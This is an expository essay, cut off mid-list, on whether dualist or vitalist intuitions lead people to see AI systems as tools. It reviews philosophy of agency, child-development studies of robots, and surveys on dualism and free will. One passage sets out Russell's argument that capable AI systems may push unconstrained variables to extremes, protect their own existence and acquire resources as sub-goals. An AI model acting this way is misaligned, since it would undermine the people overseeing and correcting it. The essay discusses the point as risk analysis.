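# Dualist intuitions about agency and the view of AI systems as tools

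## What is the claim about dualism and AI agency?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write programs, drive taxis and carry out multi-step tasks for their users. Some people call these systems tools, meaning that they do only what a user makes them do and have no goals of their own. Others think they have agency, the capacity to act towards goals. The difference matters to people who worry about AI risk because their main worry is an AI system that pursues goals nobody intended, which a tool, by definition, cannot do.

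Some writers on AI risk have an explanation for why this worry so often fails to persuade. They think most people carry an unspoken belief that living things have a special power to start new chains of cause and effect, and that inanimate things lack it. Few people would put the belief in terms of souls. It comes out instead in remarks such as "it's just statistics", which these writers take to mean that a process running by fixed rules can never act. They call the belief dualistic, after mind-body dualism, the view that minds are not physical things or are not fixed by physical things. Call their proposal the dualist explanation. It contains four claims, and the evidence might support some of them and not others:

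1. People implicitly believe that only living things can start new causal chains.
2. People believe that anything computable, meaning anything a computer could carry out step by step, lacks this power and merely runs.
3. These beliefs are the reason why people see AI systems as passive tools.
4. People who know the technical details resist the idea of AI agency most, because they see the machinery most clearly.

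The claim began as an impression that its proponents formed in conversations with sceptics. The hardest part to test is the causal one, that dualist beliefs lead people to see AI as a tool. A survey showing that many people believe in souls and that many people call AI a tool would not show that the belief produces the judgement. Better evidence would be that people who hold the belief more strongly also deny AI agency more strongly, or that a change in the belief changes the judgement.

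The word "implicitly" makes the claim harder to test. The proponents think many scientists accept in principle that humans are biochemical machines but resist the thought emotionally. If so, asking them directly may not reveal the dualist belief. But for the belief to explain anything, it has to show up somewhere, whether in reaction times, snap judgements or what people say about unusual cases.

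In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow reasons much as the proponents describe. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would have aims incompatible with human survival. Fortnow thinks of computing as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows simple instructions, works on input and memory, and produces output. He writes that such a machine has no wants. He attributes any apparent goals in an AI system to its training and sees no evidence of "independent agency". He worries more about what humans will do with AI, through malice or misplaced trust.

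Fortnow's post fits the dualist explanation only partly. He does move from "it follows instructions" to "it does not want", and he is an expert (whether experts in general resist more than other people is a separate matter). But he writes nothing about living things. Commenters on his post asked whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation and, if so, what. If brains don't, computation already produces creatures that at least appear to have desires. The dualist explanation predicts that Fortnow, if pressed, would exempt people and animals from his reasoning. He might instead answer that wanting requires something in particular, such as feelings, that computers happen to lack. Someone could hold that view without being a dualist.

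### Weaker and stronger senses of agency

People who deny that a computer has agency can mean different things by "agency". In the broadest sense, according to *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal. Nobody disputes that AI systems have agency in this sense, which is too broad to be interesting.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a combination of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of its possible actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring itself over time, learning from surprises, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, since it only triggers a fixed response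 to a stimulus. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand drifting in the current may follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in the grain steers it. Chai and Railton place a "smart" robot vacuum cleaner at a low level similar to the larva's, because it learns a map of the room, checks for dust and turns itself on or off. They see little reason not to call the larva or the vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind.

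Philosophers usually define agency more strictly. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, a being has agency if it can act intentionally, which means that its desires, beliefs or intentions cause its movements in the right way. For example, a woman who turns on a light because she wants to read acts intentionally. Whether an AI system could act intentionally depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Some people think a thing has beliefs if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. On this view, there is no obvious obstacle to AI agency. Others think that having beliefs also requires the right internal states, and it is far from clear whether AI systems have those.

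The phrase "start new causal chains" may imply something stronger still. Philosophers widely agree that an agent initiates its actions, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace to Aristotle's account of self-movement. They disagree about what initiating involves. On the standard theory, the woman initiates the action when her intention causes her hand to move, and the intention can itself have causes. Believers in agent causation think that the agent herself can start a chain of events that earlier events did not determine. Critics reply that this leaves unexplained why the action happens when it does. Most philosophers of action now explain agency through ordinary causal relations between events.

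The first claim in the dualist explanation has a modest reading and a strong one. On the modest reading, a robot vacuum that switches itself on when dust builds up has started a causal chain, as its owners know. On the strong reading it hasn't, because the dust level and the wiring had already settled what it would do. But on the most widely held philosophical account, people don't need the power to start a chain that isn't already settled in order to act either. The dualist explanation works only if people believe something like the strong reading, and believe it only of living things.

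Free choice, moral responsibility and consciousness are further questions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) separates free will from consciousness by defining each as minimally as possible. On its definitions, an outside observer could establish whether a system has free will, while consciousness is a matter of first-person experience, so an AI system might conceivably have free will and feel nothing. Anyone who finds that absurd probably has a more demanding notion of free will in mind. People often use "agency" in different senses too, so two people who disagree about AI agency may disagree only about what the word means.

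The software industry has added to the confusion by using "AI agent" for an AI system that takes many steps and uses software on a user's behalf. Such a system usually has a large language model (LLM), which learns to predict text, at its core. Calling it an agent doesn't settle whether it has agency. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) cautions software engineers that "AI agent" is a technical label and that agency means something rather different in philosophy.

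### Mechanisms and computable processes

A mechanism, such as a clock or the robot vacuum, is a system whose behaviour follows from its parts and their arrangement. To call the vacuum a tool is to deny that it has goals, and that doesn't follow from its being a mechanism without a further argument. The second claim on the list is that people make this argument.

A process is computable if a computer could carry it out by following a step-by-step procedure, but that does not make it predictable. Fortnow himself cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general method can take any program's code and decide whether what the program computes has a given property, except for trivial properties that every program has or none does. He warns against mistaking this kind of opacity for agency. This is a fair warning, because a system can be opaque without wanting anything.

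A computable system can produce things its makers did not put into it. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found entirely new moves. Chai and Railton report that it played better as its developers removed human input.

The dualist explanation also uses "computable" and "reducible to a known process" interchangeably, though something can be one without being the other. If biologists had mapped every cell of a worm and could calculate each of its movements, someone who reserves agency for living things would still call the worm an agent, but someone who denies agency to whatever science has fully explained would not. Both might call a chatbot a tool today, so we can't tell from their opinions about chatbots which belief they hold.

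### Mind-body dualism and the life-machine division

The worm example helps distinguish mind-body dualism, which is a view about minds, from the life-machine division, which is the view that living things can act and machines cannot. A person can hold the second view whatever they believe about souls. People often hold both, but the history of biology shows that they are separate.

René Descartes, the best-known dualist, thought that only humans had an immaterial mind. He considered animals and the human body to be automata that differed from artificial devices only in their degree of complexity (Bechtel and Richardson, 1998, *Vitalism*). On this view, a dog belongs in the same category as a clock. The vitalists opposed him. They held that life needs a special non-physical principle, or at least follows principles of its own, so they grouped dogs with humans rather than with clocks.

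Some vitalists did this without any theory of the mind. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat (1771–1802) thought that living tissue had two basic properties, sensibility and contractility, which God had given to some matter much as he gave gravity to all matter. The embryologist Hans Driesch came to vitalism through an experiment. In 1891 he separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo after its first division, and each cell grew into a smaller but complete embryo, which half of a machine such as a clock could not do. Driesch later concluded that physical laws limit what an embryo can become but don't determine the outcome, and that a non-physical factor he called an entelechy directs the process. The role he gave this factor in sea urchin embryos closely resembles the power to start new causal chains.

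The belief that the dualist explanation attributes to people looks more like Driesch's than Descartes's, since it groups animals with humans and sets machines apart. The name "dualist" is therefore a little misleading, and it could lead researchers to look for the wrong evidence. Whether people believe in souls would not settle whether they think a dog can act and a robot cannot. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account of "minimal agency" the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, distinguish organisms from machines without appealing to souls. They credit bacteria with agency but not existing machines, because they hold that agency requires a metabolism that keeps the organism going. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous, includes a similar objection about intelligence, that only biological systems, or systems quite unlike computers,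 can be truly intelligent. It lists dualism as one possible ground for this objection and special quantum effects in living brains as another.

Wolfe points out in *Vitalism* that people have applied the term "vitalism" to theories with little in common, so anyone who calls the public intuitively vitalist has to specify which belief they mean. According to Bechtel and Richardson, vitalism now has no credibility as a theory in biology, but we can infer little from that about what people assume when they see a dog and a robot side by side.

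### Doubts about the explanation

People who follow the AI risk debate have raised several good objections to the dualist explanation. One is that two of its proponents' claims are hard to reconcile. They hold that most people see AI as a passive tool, but also that people without technical knowledge, who are the large majority, accept AI agency more readily than experts do. Proponents can answer that non-experts treat AI as a black box and go along with whoever sounds convincing. That may be true, but then proponents give up much of their claim that a deep belief governs what ordinary people think.

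Another, simpler explanation is that people expect AI to be like the computers they know best, which wait for instructions because most buyers want them to. People can generalise from experience in this way without any metaphysics. This explanation and others like it need evidence of their own.

Another objection is that the explanation uses "agentic" in two senses. The word first means that an AI system acts rather than waits passively, and later that it has a power to act independently of the past. An engineer can build a machine that is agentic in the first sense out of ordinary parts. A person who denies that machines are agentic in the second sense may be right, and may be just as ready to believe that a machine could pursue a goal.

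### What is at stake

That last possibility matters because some well-known dismissals of AI risk have depended on a demanding sense of agency. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses two of them. MIRI works on AI risk and was defending its own position. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had called AI "a tool, not a threat" because he thought nobody would soon build a machine with the will to do harm. The philosopher John Searle went further and wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued explicitly that a malicious machine would need real malice and that real malice requires consciousness, rather than a power reserved for living things.

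The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Brooks and others that consciousness was irrelevant. He was worried about the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a badly specified objective. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

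This argument requires agency only in the sense of acting towards goals, not agent causation, feelings or life. An AI system can adopt unintended goals as means to the goals it was given. Chai and Railton observe that humans still set most of the end goals of AI systems, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger names the destination, and the driverless taxi decides how to get there. A person who rules out every kind of agency because "it's only a program" also rules out unintended goals of this kind and, like Fortnow, will look for the danger mainly in human misuse.

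Proponents of the dualist explanation want AI risk researchers to argue openly about free will and materialism. This may be worthwhile if hidden dualist assumptions stop people from taking the risk seriously. But if the obstacle is thirty years of experience with desktop computers that follow commands, arguing about free will is unlikely to help, and it may put off listeners who doubt that a machine could be conscious but would readily believe that it could outwit them.

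## Do people separate living agents from machines from early childhood?

The dualist explanation assumes people believe that only living things can start new causal chains. If this belief is as deep-seated as the explanation's proponents think, it should appear early, before children are taught what a computer is. Developmental psychologists have spent decades studying a closely related distinction between animate things (people and other animals) and inanimate things, including artefacts and natural objects such as rocks.

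The distinction appears early. *The foundations of the animate-inanimate distinction in infancy* reports that three-month-olds already distinguish the movement of animate things from that of inanimate objects. *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People* (Levin, Saylor and colleagues, 2006) describes Amanda Woodward's classic test of whether infants also expect people to have goals. Infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the right rather than a ball on the left. Then the toys changed places. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the right again, now for the ball, than when it reached to the left for the bear. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have understood that the person wanted the bear. They showed no such preference when a rod reached for the toys instead of a hand.

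This could mean that infants separate living things from machines in their first year, but it could also be because they have seen many hands at work and few rods. Experience clearly matters. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports five experiments with 117 infants. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for objects, did not expect people to reach for objects rather than places, but they quickly learned which of the two a particular person was after. Infants can also learn about machines. *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things* (Saylor, Somanader and colleagues, 2010) cites a study in which infants were surprised when a person talked to a humanoid robot, unless they had earlier seen the robot respond to someone.

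In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a review by the psychologists John Opfer and Susan Gelman for the claim that infants distinguish living from nonliving things. They add that this early division grows into the expectation that living things pursue goals while nonliving things behave by rote. By the age of four, children think only animate things have brains, according to research cited in *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects*.

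Children also reason in the opposite direction, from goals to life. When Opfer and Robert Siegler told five-year-olds that plants can move towards goals, the children inferred that plants are alive. A child who reasons this way treats action as a sign of life, rather than assuming that a thing must be alive to act. A machine that acted convincingly might therefore seem alive to her.

### Robots and remote controls

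Robots make a good test because they have features of both living agents and machines. Saylor and colleagues showed 36 children pictures of a girl, a video camera and two humanoid robots. They asked whether each one could see, could think, was born, was alive, had wires inside, and needed tools to put it together. Of the 22 four-year-olds, 13 consistently answered as if the robots were machines, and none consistently answered as if they were living things. In this group, 16% said that the robots could think, and 91% said that the girl could. Of the 14 three-year-olds, one treated the robots as machines, one treated them as living things, and 12 fitted neither pattern.

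Children seem to learn during the preschool years to group robots with cameras. But *Searching for signs of intelligent life* (2005) found that its 60 participants, aged four to seven, began to set robots apart from other familiar things as they gained experience with intelligent technologies. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if*, raise the possibility that children are forming a new category for lifelike robots.

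However, children answer differently when they see something move than when they see a still picture. Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, introduced 66 four- and five-year-olds to a wheeled metal robot with a head and eyes. The experimenter called it Sparky and "he". For half the children, the robot turned towards a ball, drove up to it, hit it and backed away, apparently on its own. The other children saw the same movements, but only after the experimenter pressed a red or green button. The buttons were fake, and a second experimenter steered the robot from the next room in both conditions.

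The researchers then asked whether Sparky could see, think, remember the child and count to five. Children answered yes to 59% of these questions when the robot seemed to move by itself and to 40% when they had seen the buttons. The figures were 90% for a person and 11% for a television. Children answered yes to only 30% and 23% of questions about biology (whether Sparky was alive, got hungry or had a mommy) in the same two conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

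Both groups judged the same machine, so a division between living things and machines does not explain why one group credited it with fewer mental capacities. The ratings fell when children had evidence that somebody else had started Sparky's movements, which made it more like a tool. Without that evidence, many children said that a metal box could see and remember but was not alive, which a child who believed that only living things can act would be unlikely to say. Somanader (2008), in *Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots*, found a similar split in a thesis that compared three robots. Children gave more psychological properties to robots that behaved in a more lifelike way, but their answers about biology stayed the same.

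The remote-control result has two weaknesses. Only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds correctly answered whether Sparky moved by himself or something else made him move, so many may have misunderstood the set-up or the question. The name "Sparky" and the pronoun "he" probably also encouraged generous answers. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the comparison between the groups, because both groups heard the name and the researchers adjusted for whether children had answered the question correctly.

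### Shapes that chase and dots that jump

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of moving geometrical shapes. Viewers described the shapes as characters who chased one another and hid. *Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) cites the study as evidence that movement can be enough to make something seem to have a mind, even when nothing about it looks human. But the viewers knew that triangles are not alive, and they may have been telling a story about the film, as people do with cartoons. People can say that a triangle "wants" to escape without believing that it does.

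Infants are less likely to be playing along. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra showed twelve-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle, then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump, now pointless, than when it took a straight path, even though the straight path was the new movement. They seem to have expected the circle to reach its goal efficiently. Wilkinson and Bell (2016), in *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, treat this expectation as part of representing something as an agent. On their account, we assume that an agent wants the world to be a certain way and will act sensibly, given its information, to bring that about. Mandler (2012) proposes that, from the beginning, infants interpret certain paths as directed at an object or place, whether or not the moving thing is animate.

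Efficiency can't be the only cue, because many intentional actions, such as dancing, aren't an efficient way of getting to anything (Schachner and Carey, 2013). Responsiveness is another cue. Susan Johnson and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a furry, faceless object that beeped and flashed back when the infant babbled or moved. When the object then turned, infants followed its "gaze", as they would a person's. They followed it much less when the object had beeped and flashed at random.

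Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, had infants and adults watch an unfamiliar object interact with an experimenter. They concluded from four experiments that a well-timed response doesn't by itself make onlookers see the object as an intentional agent, and that the social context guides their judgement. Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman (1996) make a similar claim about movement in the subtitle of *Distinguishing between animates and inanimates*, "not by motion alone".

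What people believe about a moving thing also changes how they see it. In an experiment by Jeffrey Zacks, participants watched shapes move at random and marked where one meaningful unit of movement ended and the next began. Those who believed the shapes stood for people in a room divided the movements into fewer, larger units than those who knew the movements were random.

### Which comes first, the machine or the mind?

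Adults see minds in simple shapes but also recognise machines as machines, and psychologists disagree about which response comes first. The more common view, which Baker and colleagues summarise as "anthropomorphize first, ask questions later", is that people first treat anything that behaves a bit like a person as if it had a mind, then correct themselves if they have the knowledge and motivation. Nicholas Epley and colleagues developed a theory of this kind. It fits Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's finding that people apply social norms to computers after minimal contact.

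*A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* (Jackson and Williams, 2021) summarises a contrasting account by the psychologist Daniel Levin and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, in which people's first impulse is often to distinguish sharply between humans and machines. In this account, people begin to treat the two alike only when something makes them reconsider, such as a robot that defies their expectations.

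Levin's group avoids asking people outright whether a computer has goals, because the word may mean one thing for a person and another for a computer. Instead, it uses an adult version of Woodward's infant study, described in Vanderbilt University's *Concepts About Agency*. Participants see a toy duck and a toy truck on a grid and imagine that a person, robot or computer has acted on the duck. The toys then change places. Participants who think the agent's goal was the duck should predict that it will go to the duck's new location, while those who think it has no goal should predict that it will return to the old location, where the truck now is. Another scenario asks how the agent would sort six objects. The researchers count separating sweets from office supplies as the goal-directed answer, and the other option is to group the objects by size and colour.

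The group used such scenarios in 2006. *Conceptual Change in Beliefs About Agency* (Levin, Steger and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments that used them again. The table gives the share of predictions that the researchers counted as goal-directed.

| Participants | Human | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 adults, each judging one agent (2006) | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 37 students who first saw robots inspecting objects (2011) | 90% | 44% | 34% |
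| 36 students who saw no robot (2011) | 83% | 27% | 25% |

In all three experiments, people expected more goal-directed behaviour from a human than from a computer, but they didn't reliably distinguish the robot from the computer, even though the robot in the 2006 study had a head, arms and legs.

The 2006 paper tested the same question in another way. In it, 23 students learned about invented mental processes in a person called John and judged whether a computer would have them too. They said it would for 64% of processes such as grouping memories by time, but for only 39% of those that involved understanding what other people want or believe. The students were evidently more willing to accept that a computer processes information than that it understands minds.

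It is less clear whether the toy scenarios measure belief in goals. Woo's infants learned that a person could be reaching for a place, and an adult could likewise think that a robot's goal is to reach the top left square. Answers to the sorting scenario also depend on what people think a machine can do. A participant in 2011 might have doubted that a computer could recognise a sweet, which today's image-recognition systems do easily. However, *Concepts About Agency* reports that people's predictions correlate with their answers to direct questions about goals, so the scenarios probably measure belief in goals to some extent.

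### Does further thought give machines goals?

The second half of Levin's account, that people grant machines more agency after further thought, has weaker support. Some of it comes from response times. Levin, Saylor and Lynn (2010), in *Distinguishing first-line defaults and second-line conceptualization in reasoning*, found that people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who took longer. This is weak evidence for the account because the slower participants had changed their predictions about the human. A person who decides on reflection that John might just return to the same spot has narrowed the gap without granting the computer more agency.

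The 2011 experiments were designed to prompt reflection. In the first, students watched a short video about a robot. One version described it as OSCAR, who was curious and developing his own goals, and the other as V5, which ran programs to identify objects. The description made little difference to the average predictions, which were goal-directed 47% of the time for OSCAR and 40% for V5. In the second experiment, half the students spent ten minutes writing about the differences between human and computer intelligence and between living and nonliving things. This didn't change the average predictions either.

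The researchers did find a correlation with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs conflict. Among students who had heard about OSCAR or had written the essays, those who reported more dissonance made more goal-directed predictions for computers (correlations of 0.64 and 0.58, in groups of 19 and 18). Since the average predictions did not change, the students with little dissonance must have shifted away from such predictions or started lower. Thinking about life and machines may have made people's views on machine agency diverge rather than moving everyone towards it.

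Baker and colleagues followed this up with larger samples. They asked 122 Americans to write in support of believing or not believing in God, an exercise meant to create inner conflict, and then showed them a video in which a woman looks for her keys and finds a small robot holding them. People who felt more dissonance rated the robot as having more of a mind, but the average rating was only 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. A second experiment with 115 people found the same link. The essays had inconsistent effects. Arguing against belief lowered the ratings in the first experiment, and arguing against the assigned statement raised them in the second. In an earlier study by Levin's group, people worked alongside a robot of very limited ability, but there the people who felt more dissonance attributed fewer goals to computers. Reflection seems to move people towards the view that the robot's performance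 suggests.

One experiment by members of the group even points towards the opposite account. Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Analyzing Action for Agents with Varying Cognitive Capacities*, asked 20 students to divide videos of a person tidying a room into the segments that a given observer would find easiest to understand. For a human observer they made 4.5 breaks on average, mostly where the person completed a goal. For a machine they made 9, dividing the video more nearly into individual arm movements. The students marked breaks while the video played and then had time to adjust them. The adjustments reliably increased the number of breaks only for the machine, so more time widened the gap. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that people may start from their own point of view and then correct for the machine, much as the default view would predict. They also offer a more mundane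 explanation, that people miss some of the many small movements while the video is running.

A better test would ask the same people about the same machine twice, once under time pressure and once with time to think. On the default view, their belief in the machine's goals should fall when they have more time, and on Levin's it should rise. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion is that the two camps have mostly measured different things. People can be polite to a computer out of habit and still predict, when asked, that it will behave by rote. Levin's experiments do show that adults readily distinguish humans from machines, which is the finding that matters most for the dualist explanation.

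### Cues and categories

The evidence fits an intuition with two parts. The first is a sensitivity to movement that seems to start from within, efficient progress towards a goal, and well-timed responses. These cues can make circles and furry objects, as well as people, seem like agents. The second part is knowledge about kinds of things, which children build up with experience and which can override that impression. A child who sees a remote control, or an adult who hears the word "computer", has a reason to doubt that the movement is a sign of agency.

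Martini and colleagues found a sharp effect of category using still images. They showed 160 people faces that changed in small steps from a mechanical-looking robot to a humanoid one and then to a human. Ratings of mind barely changed between the two robots, even though the second looked more human, and rose only once human features appeared.

Yet people don't always judge a robot by its category alone. Adults in Levin's experiments predicted more goal-directed behaviour from a robot after closely following it through a series of choices. Killingsworth and colleagues found that a human name and the pronoun "him" made no difference to how people divided the videos. But in a second experiment they described a robot with a basic grasp of how human actions relate to objects and past experience, and participants divided the videos for it much as they did for a human. This judgement concerns what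 a robot can understand, which is narrower than agency, but the participants still knew it was a machine.

The evidence for the dualist explanation is mixed. People put living things and machines in different categories from an early age, and they expect less goal-directed behaviour from machines. But they don't seem to follow a rule that only living things can act, since both children and adults make exceptions for nonliving things that behave in the right way. The studies also provide no evidence about the strong reading of "starting a new causal chain", on which earlier events must not have settled what the agent does. A child who says that Sparky moved by himself can also believe that wires and a battery made him go. Whether adults hold some further belief about minds and bodies that rules this out is a separate question.

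The remote-control experiment suggests another way to understand the claim that a computer "only does what its programmers tell it to do". People who say this may think that a person outside the machine started the action, as the children did when they saw the buttons. That would be a belief about who is in control, and it could change if they watched a machine do things nobody had told it to do.

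## Are people dualists, and does that explain why they deny agency to machines?

A child may know that a machine such as Sparky runs on wires and a battery, but think that something quite different makes people act. If adults think that people act because they have a soul, which engineers can't install in a machine, that could explain why they expect so little of machines. This explanation requires that many people are dualists, at least by instinct, and that their dualism affects what they think a machine can do. For more than twenty years, psychologists have debated whether people have this instinct. They have studied its consequences for machines much less, and mostly in relation to free will and blame, which demand more than the capacity to act towards goals.

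### Are people natural dualists?

The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 2004 that people are natural-born dualists. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signaling*, explains the idea through two methods people use to predict events. They predict how a ball will roll from physical quantities such as its mass and size, and they predict which shelf a shopper will walk to from what the shopper wants and believes. Both methods apply to human beings, who have physical properties as well as wants and beliefs. Bloom and the cognitive psychologist Iris Berent think that the clash between the two methods gives people the impression that they are made of two things, a body and an immaterial soul. On this account, people would become dualists even without religious or philosophical teaching.

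Bloom's account supports the dualist explanation less than it may seem to. People who predict a computer's behaviour with the method they use for balls will see no agent there. But the account doesn't restrict the other method to living things, and viewers of Heider and Simmel's film used it on triangles.

Some of the evidence for Bloom's view comes from children. In an experiment that Mazor describes, Bruce Hood and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate things, including a live hamster. The children accepted that the second hamster had a broken tooth and a marble in its belly, like the first. They were much less willing to accept that it had the first one's memories and beliefs. Mazor concludes that children don't think the body determines what a creature remembers. The children may also have reasoned that the second hamster wouldn't remember events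 it hadn't been there for.

Mazor finds traces of dualism even among scientists who reject it. Uri Maoz and Liad Mudrik searched neuroscience papers and textbooks and found sentences such as "The brain decides when you will experience pain", in which "you" and the brain appear to be separate. Proponents of the dualist explanation need evidence of this sort, but these sentences could also reflect a habit of speech, just as astronomers talk about sunrise while knowing that the Earth turns.

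In *How to Tell a Dualist?*, Berent (2023) examined why people's intuitions about mind and body conflict. She asked participants which of their psychological traits would appear in a replica of their body, and which would appear in an afterlife. A dualist should expect knowledge, such as knowing good from bad, to survive without a body better than sensations, movements and emotions do. Participants expected this pattern in the afterlife but not in the replica. But they also expected innate traits to survive, and in a second experiment people rated the sensory and emotional traits as the more innate ones. These intuitions conflict, since an emotion should perish because it belongs to the body but survive because it is innate. Berent concludes that dualism is a "soft" constraint on people's thinking, which other intuitions can partly override.

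Her results also suggest a test of whether dualism explains people's views of robots. If people regard knowledge and thought as the least bodily part of the mind, dualism should make them doubt that a purely physical machine can think more than they doubt that it can feel. Their ratings show the opposite. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people credit a robot with moderate agency (capacities such as planning and thinking) and little experience (the capacity to feel). They rate a dog high on experience and low on agency. Someone who believes that feelings require a living body would give these ratings without having to be a dualist. Weisman and colleagues, cited in the same paper, divide the mental capacities people perceive into body, heart and mind, so a simple split between mind and body may be too coarse.

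Adults give mixed answers when researchers ask them about consciousness directly. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, a Princeton University survey published in 2025, asked the same questions about consciousness and digestion: whether each consists of something physical, whether a physical basis is necessary and sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. Participants generally described digestion as physical. They gave both physicalist and non-physicalist answers about consciousness, and those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist ones. The answers about digestion show that participants weren't simply confused by abstract questions about physical substrates. They also suggest that a general vitalism doesn't explain the non-physicalist answers, since digestion is also something that living things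 do.

More detailed questions produce less tidy results. In *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, Forstmann and Burgmer developed a questionnaire on eight philosophical views of mind and matter and tested it on 1,074 people. Participants agreed most with interactionism (mind and body are distinct and affect each other), non-reductive physicalism (the mind depends on the body but is more than the body) and mystical monism (everything belongs to one ultimate reality). Philosophers treat interactionism and non-reductive physicalism as incompatible, but in the first sample, 206 people at a British university, those who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other.

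Interactionism may be popular because of how it was worded. One item describes causation between mind and body as a two-way street, and people can agree with that simply because they have had a stomach ache before an exam. In the student sample, agreement with the plainer claim that the mind is an independent, non-physical thing that can outlive the body averaged 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly neutral. Agreement that the mind is nothing but the brain averaged 2.99. These students mostly doubted that the mind is just the brain, but they weren't convinced that it is something separate. The dualist explanation requires a stronger belief than this, because someone who thinks that minds depend on brains but are more than brains could think the same about a sufficiently complicated computer.

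### Souls and free will

Even a weak belief in dualism might matter if it shaped how people think about action. There is a simple argument that it should. If an agent can always do otherwise, regardless of what happened before, then something in the agent must be outside ordinary cause and effect, as an immaterial mind would be.

Forstmann and Burgmer (2018), in *A free will needs a free mind*, tested whether belief in dualism goes together with belief in free will. They surveyed 364 people online, then another 297 with a different free will scale. Participants rated their agreement with twelve statements about the mind, such as that each of us has a soul separate from the body or that the mind is fundamentally physical, and with statements about free will, such as "People always have the ability to do otherwise". The statements about the mind turned out to measure two beliefs, that the mind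 or soul is separate from the body and that the mind is only the brain. People who held one strongly tended to reject the other, though by no means always.

The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

| What participants believed | Correlation with belief in a separate mind | Correlation with belief that the mind is only the brain |
|---|---|---|
| People have free will (364 participants) | 0.25 | −0.08 |
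| People have free will (297 participants) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Fate settles what happens (297 participants) | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Genes and laws of nature settle what happens (297 participants) | −0.13 | 0.46 |

People who believe more strongly in a separate mind also tend to believe more strongly in free will, but the correlation is weak. Squaring it shows that each belief accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other in the first study, and about 3% in the second. The link looks stronger after Forstmann and Burgmer adjust for participants' other beliefs and for age, gender, education and politics. With those adjustments, people one standard deviation higher in dualism scored on average 0.34 standard deviations higher on belief in free will in the first study and 0.28 higher in the second.

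Two other results count against the simple argument. People who thought that the mind is only the brain believed in free will about as much as anyone else. If they had thought free will required an immaterial mind, they should have believed in it less. Belief in a separate mind also correlated much more strongly with belief in fate than with belief in free will. It would be odd for someone who agrees that fate already has a plan for everyone to believe that people start causal chains that nothing earlier had settled. Perhaps such people think the soul has a destiny, and do not much care whether physics would have allowed it to do something else.

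Forstmann and Burgmer suspect that belief in a separate mind may help produce belief in free will. Both beliefs were stronger among people who trust their hunches, but the link between them remained after the researchers controlled for this. Participants filled in the questionnaires in one sitting, so the results can't show which belief came first, and the statements about free will were only about people, not machines.

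Other researchers disagree about how close the link is. A 2019 study by Wisniewski and colleagues, which Forstmann and Burgmer later cite, found that belief in free will is more closely associated with dualism than with rejecting determinism. In 2010, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked people what they think it means to have free will. As Monroe recounts in In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics*, people talked about making choices, acting on their desires and being reasonably free of coercion, and didn't mention souls. In a small survey by the philosopher Alfred Mele, participants still credited a person with free will after he drew their attention to a physicalist view of the world, but not once they learned that the person was under the influence of a drug that causes compliance.

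### The cyborg and the robot

People might define free will in terms of choice but still judge others, without noticing, by whether they have a soul. Monroe raises this objection himself, and in 2014 he, Kyle Dillon and Malle published two experiments designed to test it. These experiments come closer than any others to testing the dualist explanation.

In the first experiment, which Brown University describes, 197 people recruited online each read about one character who broke rules in seven ways, some more serious than others. The character was one of the following:

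- an ordinary human
- a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

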